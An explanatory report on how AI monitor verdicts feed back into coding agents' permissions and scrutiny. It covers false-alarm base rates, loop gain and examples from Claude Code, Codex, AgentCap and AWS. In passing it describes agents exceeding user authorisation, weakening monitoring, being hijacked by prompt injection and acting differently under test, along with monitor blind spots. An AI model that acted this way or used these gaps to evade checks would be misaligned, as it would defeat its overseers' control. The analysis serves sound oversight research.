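# Feedback loops between AI monitor verdicts and AI agent permissions

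## What the loop is and how it can go wrong

A feedback loop between monitor verdicts and agent permissions exists when automated judgements of an AI agent's past actions determine how freely it may act next and how closely software monitors it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to edit files, run commands, query databases or send messages. Because a wrong command can delete data or publish a secret, many developers put a second automated system between the agent and its tools to check what the agent is about to do. Some operators also keep a running measure of each agent's results on these checks and use it to set the agent's permissions. A mistaken verdict can then affect what the agent is allowed to do later, as well as the action being checked.

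Human approval worked badly, and automated checks have partly replaced it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

### One false alarm, step by step

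A hypothetical company sells booking software to ferry operators and runs a coding agent on its own code. An engineer asks the agent to delete the old branches (parallel copies of the code) listed in a planning ticket. The agent opens the ticket, finds eleven names, and issues a command to delete those branches from the shared server.

Before the command runs, the company's monitor checks it. A monitor is an automated system, here another language model, that judges whether an agent's action is harmful or unauthorised. This one receives the engineer's request and the command but not the text of the ticket, so it has no evidence that anyone chose those eleven branches. It returns a flag, which is a verdict that the action is suspect and can be wrong. This flag is a false alarm, because the engineer did want the branches gone. Real monitors can lack the same kind of evidence. The one described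 in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives no tool outputs, because hostile text in them might sway it, so it cannot tell whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up.

A blocked command delays the work by a few minutes. In this company, though, the flag also lowers the agent's standing, a stored score that summarizes its record and is used in later decisions. Standing runs from 0 to 100, and the agent began at 80. Each flag subtracts 10 points, and each day without a flag restores 5. Below 75, the agent's permissions (the tools, data and actions it may use without further approval) shrink, so an engineer must now approve every command it runs on the shared server. The monitor's strictness, meaning how much of the agent's activity it checks and how little evidence is enough for a flag, rises at the same time. It now checks every action instead of one in five, and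 flags actions on weaker evidence.

Suppose the agent performs 200 actions a day, all of them acceptable, under both the old and the new settings. Under the old settings, the monitor checked 40 a day and wrongly flagged 0.5% of those, an average of one false alarm every five days, and the agent's standing rose by about two points on an average day. Under the new settings, the monitor checks all 200, and the lower bar for suspicion doubles its error rate to 1%, so it raises an average of two false alarms a day. Only 13% of days now pass without a flag, and the agent loses 19 points on an average day. A first day without flags would bring its standing back to 75. If the first day instead brings the usual two flags, its standing drops to 50, and climbing straight back to 75 takes five days in a row without a flag, which has a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

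These rules are harsh, and their effect depends heavily on the starting score. An agent that started at 100 would need three flags close together before anything happened.

### Why most flags can be false

How much harm such a loop does depends on how often flags are wrong, and they can be wrong most of the time even when the monitor is good. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful. The monitor catches 80% of these, which gives 800 true flags. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, which gives 4,995 false ones. Of 5,795 flags, 14% are right. In general, if π is the harmful share of all actions, R the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and F the share of acceptable actions that it flags, then the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

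precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, precision depends more on F than on the share of harmful actions the monitor catches. Catching every harmful action would raise precision only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to 62%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument for computer security. Its hypothetical network produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

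The rates in the example are close to measured ones. Anthropic found that its monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in a thousand were harmful, about 17% of such a monitor's flags would be correct. Its first stage, a fast filter, wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so about 1% of that filter's flags would be correct.

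The harmful share is the least certain of the three numbers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a survey of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions it drew from a public dataset. A session contains many actions, so the share of individual actions that are harmful must be much lower.

Tests on agents show the same pattern, though the figures vary. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied agents that had been turned against their users by planted instructions. One of their detectors ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same 2% rate, a ready-made monitor running on a commercial model would be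 right in 5% of its flags on one benchmark and 32% on another. Test data often hide the problem because they contain so many bad runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that about 97% to 99% of flags were correct on a pool in which 87% of runs were failures, but warns that most flags are false alarms at realistic failure rates.

A flag is still useful evidence. In the worked example, it raises the probability that an action is harmful from 0.1% to 14%, which is ample reason to check the action again but a weak reason for a lasting penalty that nobody reviews.

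False alarms are also unevenly distributed. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of harmless calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did, because flags clustered in the same episodes. An agent whose ordinary duties include deleting and deploying things will therefore tend to collect false alarms. A score that treats each flag as separate evidence may count the same misjudgement several times.

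### Errors that fade, compound or lock in

Many false alarms have no lasting effect. Anthropic says that a wrong block in its coding agent leads to a single retry, in which the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. OpenAI's system works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which the reviewing model denied 7 of 10,000 actions, and in 4 of those cases the agent continued by a safer path. A false alarm affects later tasks only if something carries over to them.

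Compounding occurs when an error grows as it passes round the loop. It can be measured by the loop gain, the average number of further flags that one extra flag causes through the change in standing. If the gain is g, and each further flag has the same effect as the one before, a single false alarm leads to 1 + g + g² + … flags in all. For g below 1 the sum is 1/(1 − g), so one flag becomes two at a gain of 0.5 and five at a gain of 0.8. At a gain of 1 or above the sum has no limit, and flags multiply until something else stops them. In the ferry company, the first false alarm causes 1.8 extra false alarms on the next day alone.

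Lock-in means that a wrongly lowered standing cannot recover, or recovers only very slowly. The ferry company has both problems, but either can occur alone. If a company has a gain of 0.8 and wipes every score at the end of the month, a false alarm compounds to five flags and then disappears. Another company might permanently withdraw a permission after one flag. Its agent then stops making attempts of that kind, so the monitor raises no more flags for them, and the gain is zero or even negative. The error persists without growing. This case is easy to miss because a chart of flags per week would show an improvement, and the company no longer sees how the agent would have used the permission (the problem of selective labels).

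### Loops that correct errors

A loop can also shrink an error. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 papers on automated decisions about people and sorted the loops by what the decision feeds back into. The table pairs examples from their paper with counterparts in the ferry company.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example with people | Counterpart with the coding agent |
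|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Engineers stop giving work to an agent that keeps stalling |
| Individual | The subject's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | The agent, short of a tool, resorts to workarounds |
| Feature | The recorded traits that the next decision uses | A repaid loan raises a credit score | A flag lowers standing |
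| Model | The data that train or test the model | Lenders observe repayment only by people who got loans | The company retrains the monitor on the actions it chose to check |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate makes default likelier | Without the test server, the agent delivers code that fails more often |

Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop separately, on a platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users from two groups. With the sampling loop, one group shrank from 504 members to 89 and stayed there. With the outcome loop, an unbiased model developed a lasting error. With the feature loop, the platform at first underrated one group's interest, but this bias shrank to nearly nothing. With the model loop, predictions for the less interested group improved slowly, and only because noise in the data occasionally led the platform to recommend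 the item to some of its members anyway. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias.

The ferry company's central loop is a feature loop, the kind that removed bias in the simulation, but here it makes matters worse because each round adds different information. The simulated platform received accurate new data about what users liked, while the ferry company's score is updated with the monitor's verdicts, including mistaken ones, and nothing corrects it. The loop still settles because the monitor cannot check more than every action, so false alarms level off at two a day with standing at or near zero. Pagan and colleagues recommend examining where a loop settles and whether that state is desirable, rather than asking whether the feedback is positive (amplifying) or negative (damping).

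To correct its errors, a standing rule needs a way to find out which flags were right. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) simulates office computer users, each with a trust score between 0.10 and 0.95. The score changes only after an alert is confirmed as true or false. A true alert lowers the score and brings stricter review, while a false one raises it and brings lighter review. Under that rule, the branch deletion would have slightly raised the coding agent's score. Oddly, a user whose work trips many false alarms also gets lighter review than one who trips none. The rule also relies on confirmation, which is easy in a simulation. An engineer at the ferry company who investigated every flag would, at 14% precision, find nothing wrong about six times in seven, and Axelsson expected that staff in that position would soon learn to ignore alarms.

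### How far the comparison with people goes

In policing and lending, as in agent monitoring, past decisions shape the data for later ones. Police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol, and lenders learn about repayment from the people they lent to. Similarly, a monitor can flag only the actions it checks, and a company learns how agents use a permission only from the agents that have it. Any result about policing or lending that depends only on this feature should carry over to agent monitoring.

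Unlike a borrower, who is one person with one history, an AI agent may run as hundreds of copies in the morning and none by evening. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, argues that the law will need a way to divide AI systems into discrete agents with stable, coherent goals before it can hold them to account. A standing score has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the score attaches to the underlying model, one false alarm tightens the checks on every copy, though the copies together also build up a record quickly enough to outweigh a single mistake. A score attached to one session is lost when the session ends.

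An operator can also quickly reset an agent's score to its starting value, so lock-in lasts only as long as the operator leaves the rule in place. A person with a criminal record has no such remedy. But easy resets cause a problem where agents from different owners trade with one another. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an owner can sacrifice an agent's reputation for a quick gain and return under a new identity, in which case reputation may fail to restrain anyone.

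Replay has no human equivalent. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores an agent's run to any chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent carry on. As a control, it also replays the original action from the same point, which separates the effect of the change from ordinary variation between runs. The ferry company could rerun its flagged deletion on a copy of the server and see whether anything of value disappeared. The method needs an environment that responds identically every time. Models hosted remotely by vendors also change over time, so rerunning a prompt next month is "a new experiment", as *NovaFabric* (2026) puts it. Even a rerun that ends in the same decision may get there through different tool calls, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) asks testers to state what each such test holds fixed.

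The company could also run the agent through a thousand trial tasks overnight, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner. But an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the survey *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used real sessions partly for this reason.

Deterrence is the least safe assumption to carry over from people to AI agents. People who know they will lose money or liberty over a bad record have a motive to keep it clean. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not value money or liberty by default, and may also be insensitive to reputation. A lower standing still limits what an agent can do, but whether it makes the agent more careful depends on how developers trained it and what it can read about its own score.

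## How current agent systems turn flags into permissions

The ferry company is hypothetical, but agent systems released or proposed in 2026 have most of the same parts. Several keep a score for each agent. Others only count recent refusals, and one of OpenAI's schemes rates the user account through which an agent acts. In all of them a flag changes something, but this creates a loop only if the change affects how many flags come later and those flags reach the same stored record. Researchers who study how developers can supervise their own untrusted models have also proposed adjusting trust as suspicion accumulates.

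### A score that refusals push down

AgentCap, a research system from Virginia Tech, closes the loop most plainly. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put a gate between an agent and its tools. The gate applies fixed rules, with no language model involved. For each call the agent declares an intent, such as paying a bill, and the gate checks seven conditions:

- the agent is not in the sandbox, a state in which the gate grants it nothing;
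- the tool is in the policy's catalogue;
- the policy allows the declared intent for that tool;
- sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support in the user's request or another trusted source;
- the agent already holds permission for any step that has to come first;
- the new permission would not form a forbidden combination with one the agent already holds;
- the agent's trust score is high enough.

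If all seven hold, the gate issues a short-lived signed token for that one kind of action. Otherwise, it refuses.

The trust score t lies between 0 and 1, and each outcome updates it:

after a normal outcome, t becomes t + r(1 − t)

after an anomaly, t becomes t(1 − d)

By default t starts at 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3, so three anomalies in a row lower t to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second and enters the sandbox after the third. A call that ran can count as an anomaly if the surrounding software labels it one. Every refusal by the gate also counts, because an agent probing for gaps in the policy will collect refusals. But the trust score is one of the seven conditions, so the gate refuses an agent whose score is too low, and that refusal lowers the score again.

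Under Suresh and Gao's sample policy for a banking agent, the agent can lose all its permissions after one mistake and two retries. It may send money only if its trust is at least 0.8, which is the default starting value, and only if it already has permission to read the balance. Suppose the agent tries to pay a legitimate bill before asking for the balance. The gate refuses, and trust falls to 0.56. The agent then reads the balance (assuming the policy still allows that), which adds 0.0044, and tries the payment again. The gate now refuses because trust is below 0.8, and trust falls to 0.395. The gate refuses a third attempt for the same reason, and trust falls to 0.277, below the level of 0.3 at which the policy revokes everything.

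In this example, each refusal leads to one more as long as the agent keeps trying, so the loop gain is 1, and only the sandbox ends the sequence. A different agent might stop after the first refusal, since the gate returns the reason. The gain therefore depends on the agent's persistence as well as the numbers in the policy.

Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings. An agent reached the sandbox after one anomaly (with d at 0.7) to ten (with d at 0.1). Each trial also included a legitimate request, which the gate always authorised. One request per trial is too few to show how often a well-behaved agent's ordinary slips would add up and send it to the sandbox. Their benchmark results suggest that slips are fairly common. On tasks with no attack, agents' completion rates were 3 to 12 percentage points lower with the gate than without it, and Suresh and Gao list a missing prerequisite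 among the reasons for a refusal.

The gate does make agents much more secure in return. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data, the share of successful attacks fell from 33% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% for the older GPT-4o. These figures come from single runs. They also do not show how much of the protection comes from the trust score, because most of the gate's conditions do not involve it.

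AgentCap's gate checks every call by the same rules whether an agent's trust is 0.9 or 0.4, and the feedback loop changes only the agent's permissions.

### Tiers that fall at once and rise slowly

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which human oversight changes along with an agent's permissions. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance 20% each; and efficiency 15%. Safety also has a separate minimum, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a safety score below it. The total score places the agent in one of four tiers.

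| Tier | Score range | Score needed to rise into it | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | (every agent starts here) | Read and list, with two tools visible | – |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write | Approve high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify | Review anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything | Audit afterwards |

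An agent moves up a tier only after its score stays above the threshold for a full 50-action window, and it moves down when its score drops to the bottom of its range. AWS made a tier harder to regain than to keep, a design called hysteresis, to stop agents near a boundary from switching back and forth. An agent also drops immediately if its safety score falls below the minimum or if the software detects a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the material the agent reads.

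To find flags, software in this design checks six signals before each tool call and eight after it. The test for prompt injection compares text with a list of known phrases, and a single match blocks the action and reduces the agent's trust. An agent that summarises security bulletins could trigger a match by quoting an example of an attack. Other tests look for text that resembles a password or key, and for tool names that suggest destructive actions. AWS describes these tests as fast first-pass filters and adds a second layer of rules outside the agent's process to catch attacks they miss. The second layer doesn't help when the filters have already blocked a harmless action.

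A demotion could then produce more flags, because it could lower two parts of the score, consistency and efficiency, which together make up 35% of the total. Consistency falls when an agent's pattern of tool use changes, and demotion to probation forces such a change by leaving the agent with two tools. Efficiency falls when an agent retries, as it might when its usual method is no longer available.

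Human reviewers also affect the safety score, because the share of proposed actions they reject puts a ceiling on it. A rejection rate of 30%, for example, limits the score to 70. Reviewers have little chance to reject an autonomous agent's actions, since they only audit them afterwards. Once the agent falls to the supervised tier, every high-risk proposal goes to a person who can reject it. These rejections add a judgement that does not come from the monitor, which the ferry company's loop lacked. However, a run of approvals only lifts the ceiling and adds no points, so a reviewer who sees that the demotion was a mistake cannot directly reverse it through the score.

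When a tier forbids a tool outright, the software removes that tool from the list the agent receives. This strongly counteracts the feedback loop, because an agent is unlikely to call a tool that is not on its list. A demoted agent in Amazon's design should therefore receive few of the refusals that lower the score in AgentCap.

How these effects balance is an open question. AWS offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template but gives no false-alarm rates or trial results for them. A database stores each agent's current tier and its history, and the software checks the tier on every call, so a demotion on Monday still applies to an unrelated task on Tuesday.

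### Counters that last for one session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps much less. In its auto mode, most file reads and most edits inside the project need no review. Shell commands, web requests and other riskier actions go to a two-stage monitor. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it answers, and the second verdict replaces the first. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

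| | Harmless real actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent, while trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

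These rates come from a monitor running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September 2026 the default was Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic has also given the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In August it reported that, after those changes, the monitor's miss rate on artificial attacks built by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%, but it did not publish a new false-alarm rate. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, had included at least one block. That figure includes mistaken blocks, so it cannot support Anthropic's conclusion that the monitor does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks.

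Auto mode tracks an agent's standing with two counters. One counts consecutive blocks and resets to zero after any allowed action. The other counts all blocks in the session and resets only when it reaches its own limit. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. The user can restore the agent's permissions with one click, because approving the action on the screen switches auto mode back on.

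False alarms are not independent. If the monitor lacks some fact about the user's systems, it may block a harmless step and then each variation the agent tries, which reaches the first limit in a minute. Independent false alarms would seldom trigger either limit. At a rate of 0.4%, 20 of them would take about 5,000 checked actions, and the chance that three given actions in a row would all set off false alarms is about 1 in 16 million. Anthropic says in its current documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor is missing context, and it advises users to report false alarms or have an administrator list the systems they trust. Under the ferry company's rule, by contrast, repeated blocks count as the agent's fault.

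Blocks do not make this monitor stricter. Once they reach the limit, a person takes over the decisions, so more blocks mean fewer monitor verdicts. The user can also overrule the monitor. If the ferry company's agent ran in auto mode, the engineer could clear the blocked deletion by naming the eleven branches. Saying in general that deleting is fine would probably not be enough, because the monitor requires the user to name both the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. Such an approval normally covers one action, so a similar deletion next week could be blocked again by the same error, even though the agent has no standing that carries the error forward.

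When Anthropic first described auto mode, reaching either limit in an unattended run ended the whole process. According to the current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work. False alarms can no longer destroy hours of progress by ending the run. The change also removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, since each new attempt now faces only the same check as the first.

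Another effect of a false alarm has disappeared. In September, if the monitor refused a connection to an internet address during an unattended run, the software reused that refusal for the rest of the run. This was a small case of lock-in, since nothing the agent did could make the monitor reconsider. By late November, the monitor was judging each command together with the addresses it needed, each time.

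Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer for actions that would leave its protected workspace. Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Older denials drop out of this count, whereas Claude Code's total keeps growing throughout the session. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

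Trębacz and colleagues compared this reviewer's decisions with human decisions on real requests inside OpenAI. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, 50 reviews would produce fewer than one false denial on average, so ten false denials would suggest a shared cause. The rate is only a rough guide, because people often approve requests without reading them closely, and some of the requests the reviewer denied may have deserved refusal. It is also not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which comes from a different selection of actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

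### Checks on the account behind the agent

OpenAI also runs checks that rate the user's account. The agent has no rating of its own, but its requests through the account count toward the account's rating.

In June 2026, an OpenAI help page described how flagged requests led to extra checks for two GPT-5.6 models. Automated systems looked for risky requests about cybersecurity or biology. A single risky request could trigger an extra check on that request. A high volume of them could put every request from the account under extra checks for a time, including those about other subjects. The checks slowed responses and sometimes withheld them. New activity that the systems judged risky could extend the period, and telling OpenAI that a verdict was wrong did not lift the checks straight away. The user could retry with a faster, less capable model that had no such checks.

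OpenAI did not explain whether findings from the extra checks counted towards an extension. If they did, and the checks found risky requests that ordinary screening would have missed, then being under suspicion would itself have prolonged the suspicion, completing the feedback loop. If only findings from the screening that all accounts receive counted, the extra checks would have been a burden but would not have caused further flags.

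Even without a loop, a rule that restarts the clock can keep someone under checks for a long time. Suppose that each flag starts a fresh period of L days and that false flags arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day. The expected length of the whole spell is

(e^(λL) − 1) / λ days

OpenAI said that no single duration applied to everyone. Assuming a period of seven days, if a user is falsely flagged every ten days on average, each spell under checks would last about 10 days on average. That rises to 64 days with a false flag every two days, and to three years with one a day. People whose legitimate job is to look for security holes are the most exposed, and OpenAI offers them Trusted Access, a programme that approves people and organisations for sensitive work.

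Coding agents can easily generate a high volume of requests. If an engineer gives an agent one instruction to audit a company's code for weaknesses, it might send hundreds of requests about exploits in an afternoon. According to the June page, activity in Codex and ChatGPT would count together once the models reached both products. ChatGPT could then have answered the engineer's questions about a holiday more slowly because of the agent's requests at work.

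The passage about whole accounts was gone by July, when OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only checks on single requests, so the June rules may no longer apply in that form. But the principle survived in GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for accounts the company assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests and monitoring systems take in more context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company trained the adjustable refusals into the model itself. This is closer to the ferry company's rule than the June version was, because a poor record now lowers the threshold for refusal as well as increasing the amount of checking. OpenAI has not published how an account gets the higher-risk label, how long the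 label lasts, or whether the additional refusals help to sustain it.

Astra also has a separate monitor that checks the agent's own reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If the monitor flags a possible breach of the agent's authority, it pauses the task, and users of ChatGPT or Codex may be asked to review the action. For developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops. OpenAI warns that legitimate work will sometimes trigger the monitor, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It does not say that a pause counts against the agent or the account later.

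OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily revoke an API customer's access to its models with strong cybersecurity abilities when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. The suspension lasts seven days unless the customer appeals successfully. OpenAI says that it is still calibrating the system and that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger it. The feedback loop is fairly weak, because a suspended customer cannot send requests that might be flagged, and access returns after seven days without the customer having to show good behaviour.

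OpenAI's rules for biology and chemistry are stricter. Its *Safety checks* covers developers who label their requests with a code for each end user. If OpenAI blocks one of these codes, all future GPT-5 requests with that code fail, and the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A mistaken block therefore causes complete lock-in. OpenAI also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which removes that workaround even for users blocked by mistake. Ordinary account holders have more recourse. OpenAI can permanently close their accounts for continued violations after a warning, but they can request a review of a warning, suspension or closure.

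### Who bears the cost of another's flags

These systems set permissions for units of very different sizes, and the size determines who else a false alarm affects. The smallest unit is a single skill: *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent a separate level of autonomy for each one. An agent that often needs correcting when it deploys software could lose its autonomy for deployment but keep it for writing tests.

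| System | What has the standing | Who else a false alarm can affect | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | One skill of one agent | The person who must review that skill again | Better results plus human authorisation |
| Codex auto-review | One turn of a conversation | The user, whose task stops | A new turn |
| Claude Code auto mode | One session | The user, who must approve actions | One approval, or a new session |
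| AgentCap | One agent | Agents to which it has passed permissions | Normal outcomes, if the agent is not in the sandbox |
| Amazon's tiers | One agent | Every agent in the same chain of delegation | A full window above the threshold |
| OpenAI's account checks (June 2026) | A user's account | The user's other agents and conversations | A period without enough new flags |
| OpenAI's API suspensions | An end user or a whole organisation | Possibly everyone in the organisation | Seven days, or an appeal |

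A small unit of permission, such as a single skill, limits the damage, but evidence about it accumulates slowly. If one output in ten involves deployment, an agent has to produce 500 outputs to provide 50 for judging that skill. Weber and Taneja use human corrections as flags. A skill is demoted automatically when its correction rate gets too high. Promotion requires a recorded human decision and a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier. Read literally, the last condition prevents a skill that needed no corrections in either window from being promoted, because its rate has not fallen. Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, so they recommend monitoring the reviewer too.

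Delegation spreads the effect of a flag from one agent to others. In AgentCap, a supervising agent can pass a worker a limited version of its own permission, and the gate accepts the worker's token only if every link back to the original is still valid. If the supervisor's score falls far enough for the gate to revoke its tokens, the worker's tokens become invalid too, even if the worker's own record is clean. Amazon's rule gives a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. Both rules improve security, because a restricted agent could otherwise persuade a trusted one to act on its behalf. But they also make longer chains more likely to be affected by a mistaken demotion. If each agent has a 5% chance of being under a mistaken demotion at any moment, and the mistakes are independent, a chain of six has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

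Anthropic handles delegation in Claude Code less strictly. The monitor checks a task before the main agent hands it to a subagent (a helper agent that it starts), checks the subagent's actions as it works, and reviews the results at the end. If the monitor raises a flag in this final review, the main agent still receives the results, with a security warning at the top, and no agent loses permissions. A false alarm may lead the main agent to discard good work or may have no effect, depending on how it treats the warning.

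The largest unit that shares a record is the organisation. If a developer has not given each end user a separate code, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation for suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a company has 200 users, and each has a 1% chance in a given month of wrongly setting off a suspension, about two users a month would lose access with separate codes. Without them, there is an 87% chance that at least one user sets off a suspension and all 200 lose access. The real difference could be larger, because activity too slight to get any one user suspended might pass the threshold when OpenAI counts it together. OpenAI also says that, where separate codes are in use, it reviews the case and issues warnings before it suspends a single user. It recommends the codes but does not require them, so an end user's exposure to other people's flags depends on the developer's choice.

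## How closer watching changes the number of flags

If an operator watches an agent more closely after a flag, the agent will collect more flags even if it behaves exactly as before. The monitor may check more of its actions, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. It may also accept weaker evidence, which makes a mistake likelier on each check. For an agent that does nothing harmful, the expected number of flags a day is

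N × c × F

where N is the number of actions the agent performs, c is the share that the monitor checks, and F is the false-alarm rate.

If the monitor checks 200 actions a day by an innocent agent, the agent gets an average of 0.8 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and 17 at a rate of 8.5%. Both rates come from Anthropic's monitor, the lower from the full two-stage check and the higher from its fast first filter alone. The comparison is only illustrative, because Claude Code does not drop the second stage for agents with a poor record. At 0.4%, about 45% of days pass without a flag. At 8.5%, the chance of a day without a flag is about 1 in 50 million, so a rule that restores an agent's standing only after such a day would almost never restore it.

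The two effects multiply. Suppose the agent performs 1,000 actions a day and the monitor has been checking one in five. If the monitor started checking all of them and flagging on the weaker evidence, false alarms would rise from 0.8 a day to 85.

Checking more actions and accepting weaker evidence have different effects on precision, the share of flags that are right. Checking more actions of the same kind adds true and false flags in the same proportion, so precision doesn't change. Accepting weaker evidence lowers it. In practice, wider checking probably lowers it too, because an operator who can't check everything will start with the riskiest actions and add less risky ones later. Dividing an agent's flags by the number of its actions checked would correct for wider checking but not for weaker evidence.

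### From one flag to many

In a simple system, the loop gain g, the average number of further flags that one extra flag causes, is the product of three numbers. If a flag lowers standing by d points, each lost point adds s flags a day, and the points stay lost for T days, then

g = d × s × T

If a flag takes away 10 points, each lost point leads to 0.01 extra flags a day, and the recovery time is five days, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the recovery time raises the gain to 1, so the recovery time matters as much as the number of points lost.

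When the gain g is below 1, each flag that arises for reasons unrelated to standing leads to 1/(1 − g) flags in total, counting itself. At a gain of 0.9, that is ten flags. Once g reaches 1, flags increase until they hit whatever cap the system has.

*Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (2011) derives the same sum for self-exciting processes, in which each event can trigger others, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. According to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020), the branching ratio, which is the counterpart of the gain, equals the fraction of all events that earlier events triggered. So at a gain of 0.9, nine in ten flags would not exist without an earlier flag.

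A penalty that looks mild can produce a high gain. Suppose the monitor normally judges the innocent agent at the 0.4% rate, but each flag makes it judge six more actions at the 8.5% rate. Each of those actions adds 0.081 expected false alarms, so the gain is 0.49, and 0.8 false alarms a day become about 1.6. If each flag instead leads to 13 stricter checks, only 6.5% of a day's work, the gain is 1.05. The agent then accumulates stricter checks faster than it works through them. Eventually the monitor judges every action at the 8.5% rate, and false alarms reach their cap of 17 a day.

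Gains just below 1 are hard to recognise. At a gain of 0.9, the first ten rounds of flags, counting the initial one, produce only 65% of the eventual total, so the growth may look like slow drift. A small error in estimating the gain also changes the predicted total greatly, since a gain of 0.95 would multiply the initial number of flags by twenty rather than ten.

When each flag leads to more than one further flag on average, two identical agents could end up with very different records by chance. If the number of further flags per flag follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, about 42% of chains started by a single flag still die out.

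The gain of a rule with thresholds, like the ferry company's, depends on the agent's current score. A flag changes little when the score is 100 and a great deal when it is 80.

### Trials on probation and parole

Criminologists have tested closer watching on people, sometimes by assigning it at random. People on probation serve their sentence in the community, and people on parole were released from prison early. Both have to follow rules such as keeping appointments and staying off drugs. Breaking a rule is called a technical violation, and it can lead to prison even if it isn't a crime.

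*Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) describes the largest of these experiments, which covered 14 programmes in nine US states between 1986 and 1991. Researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 adults, none with a current conviction for a violent crime, to intensive supervision or to a control group. People under intensive supervision met an officer 5.8 times a month on average, compared with 1.6 times under routine supervision. They also faced more drug tests and stricter enforcement of the rules.

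| Within one year | Intensive supervision | Routine supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Technical violation | 65% | 38% |
| New arrest | 37% | 33% |
| Return to prison | 24% | 15% |

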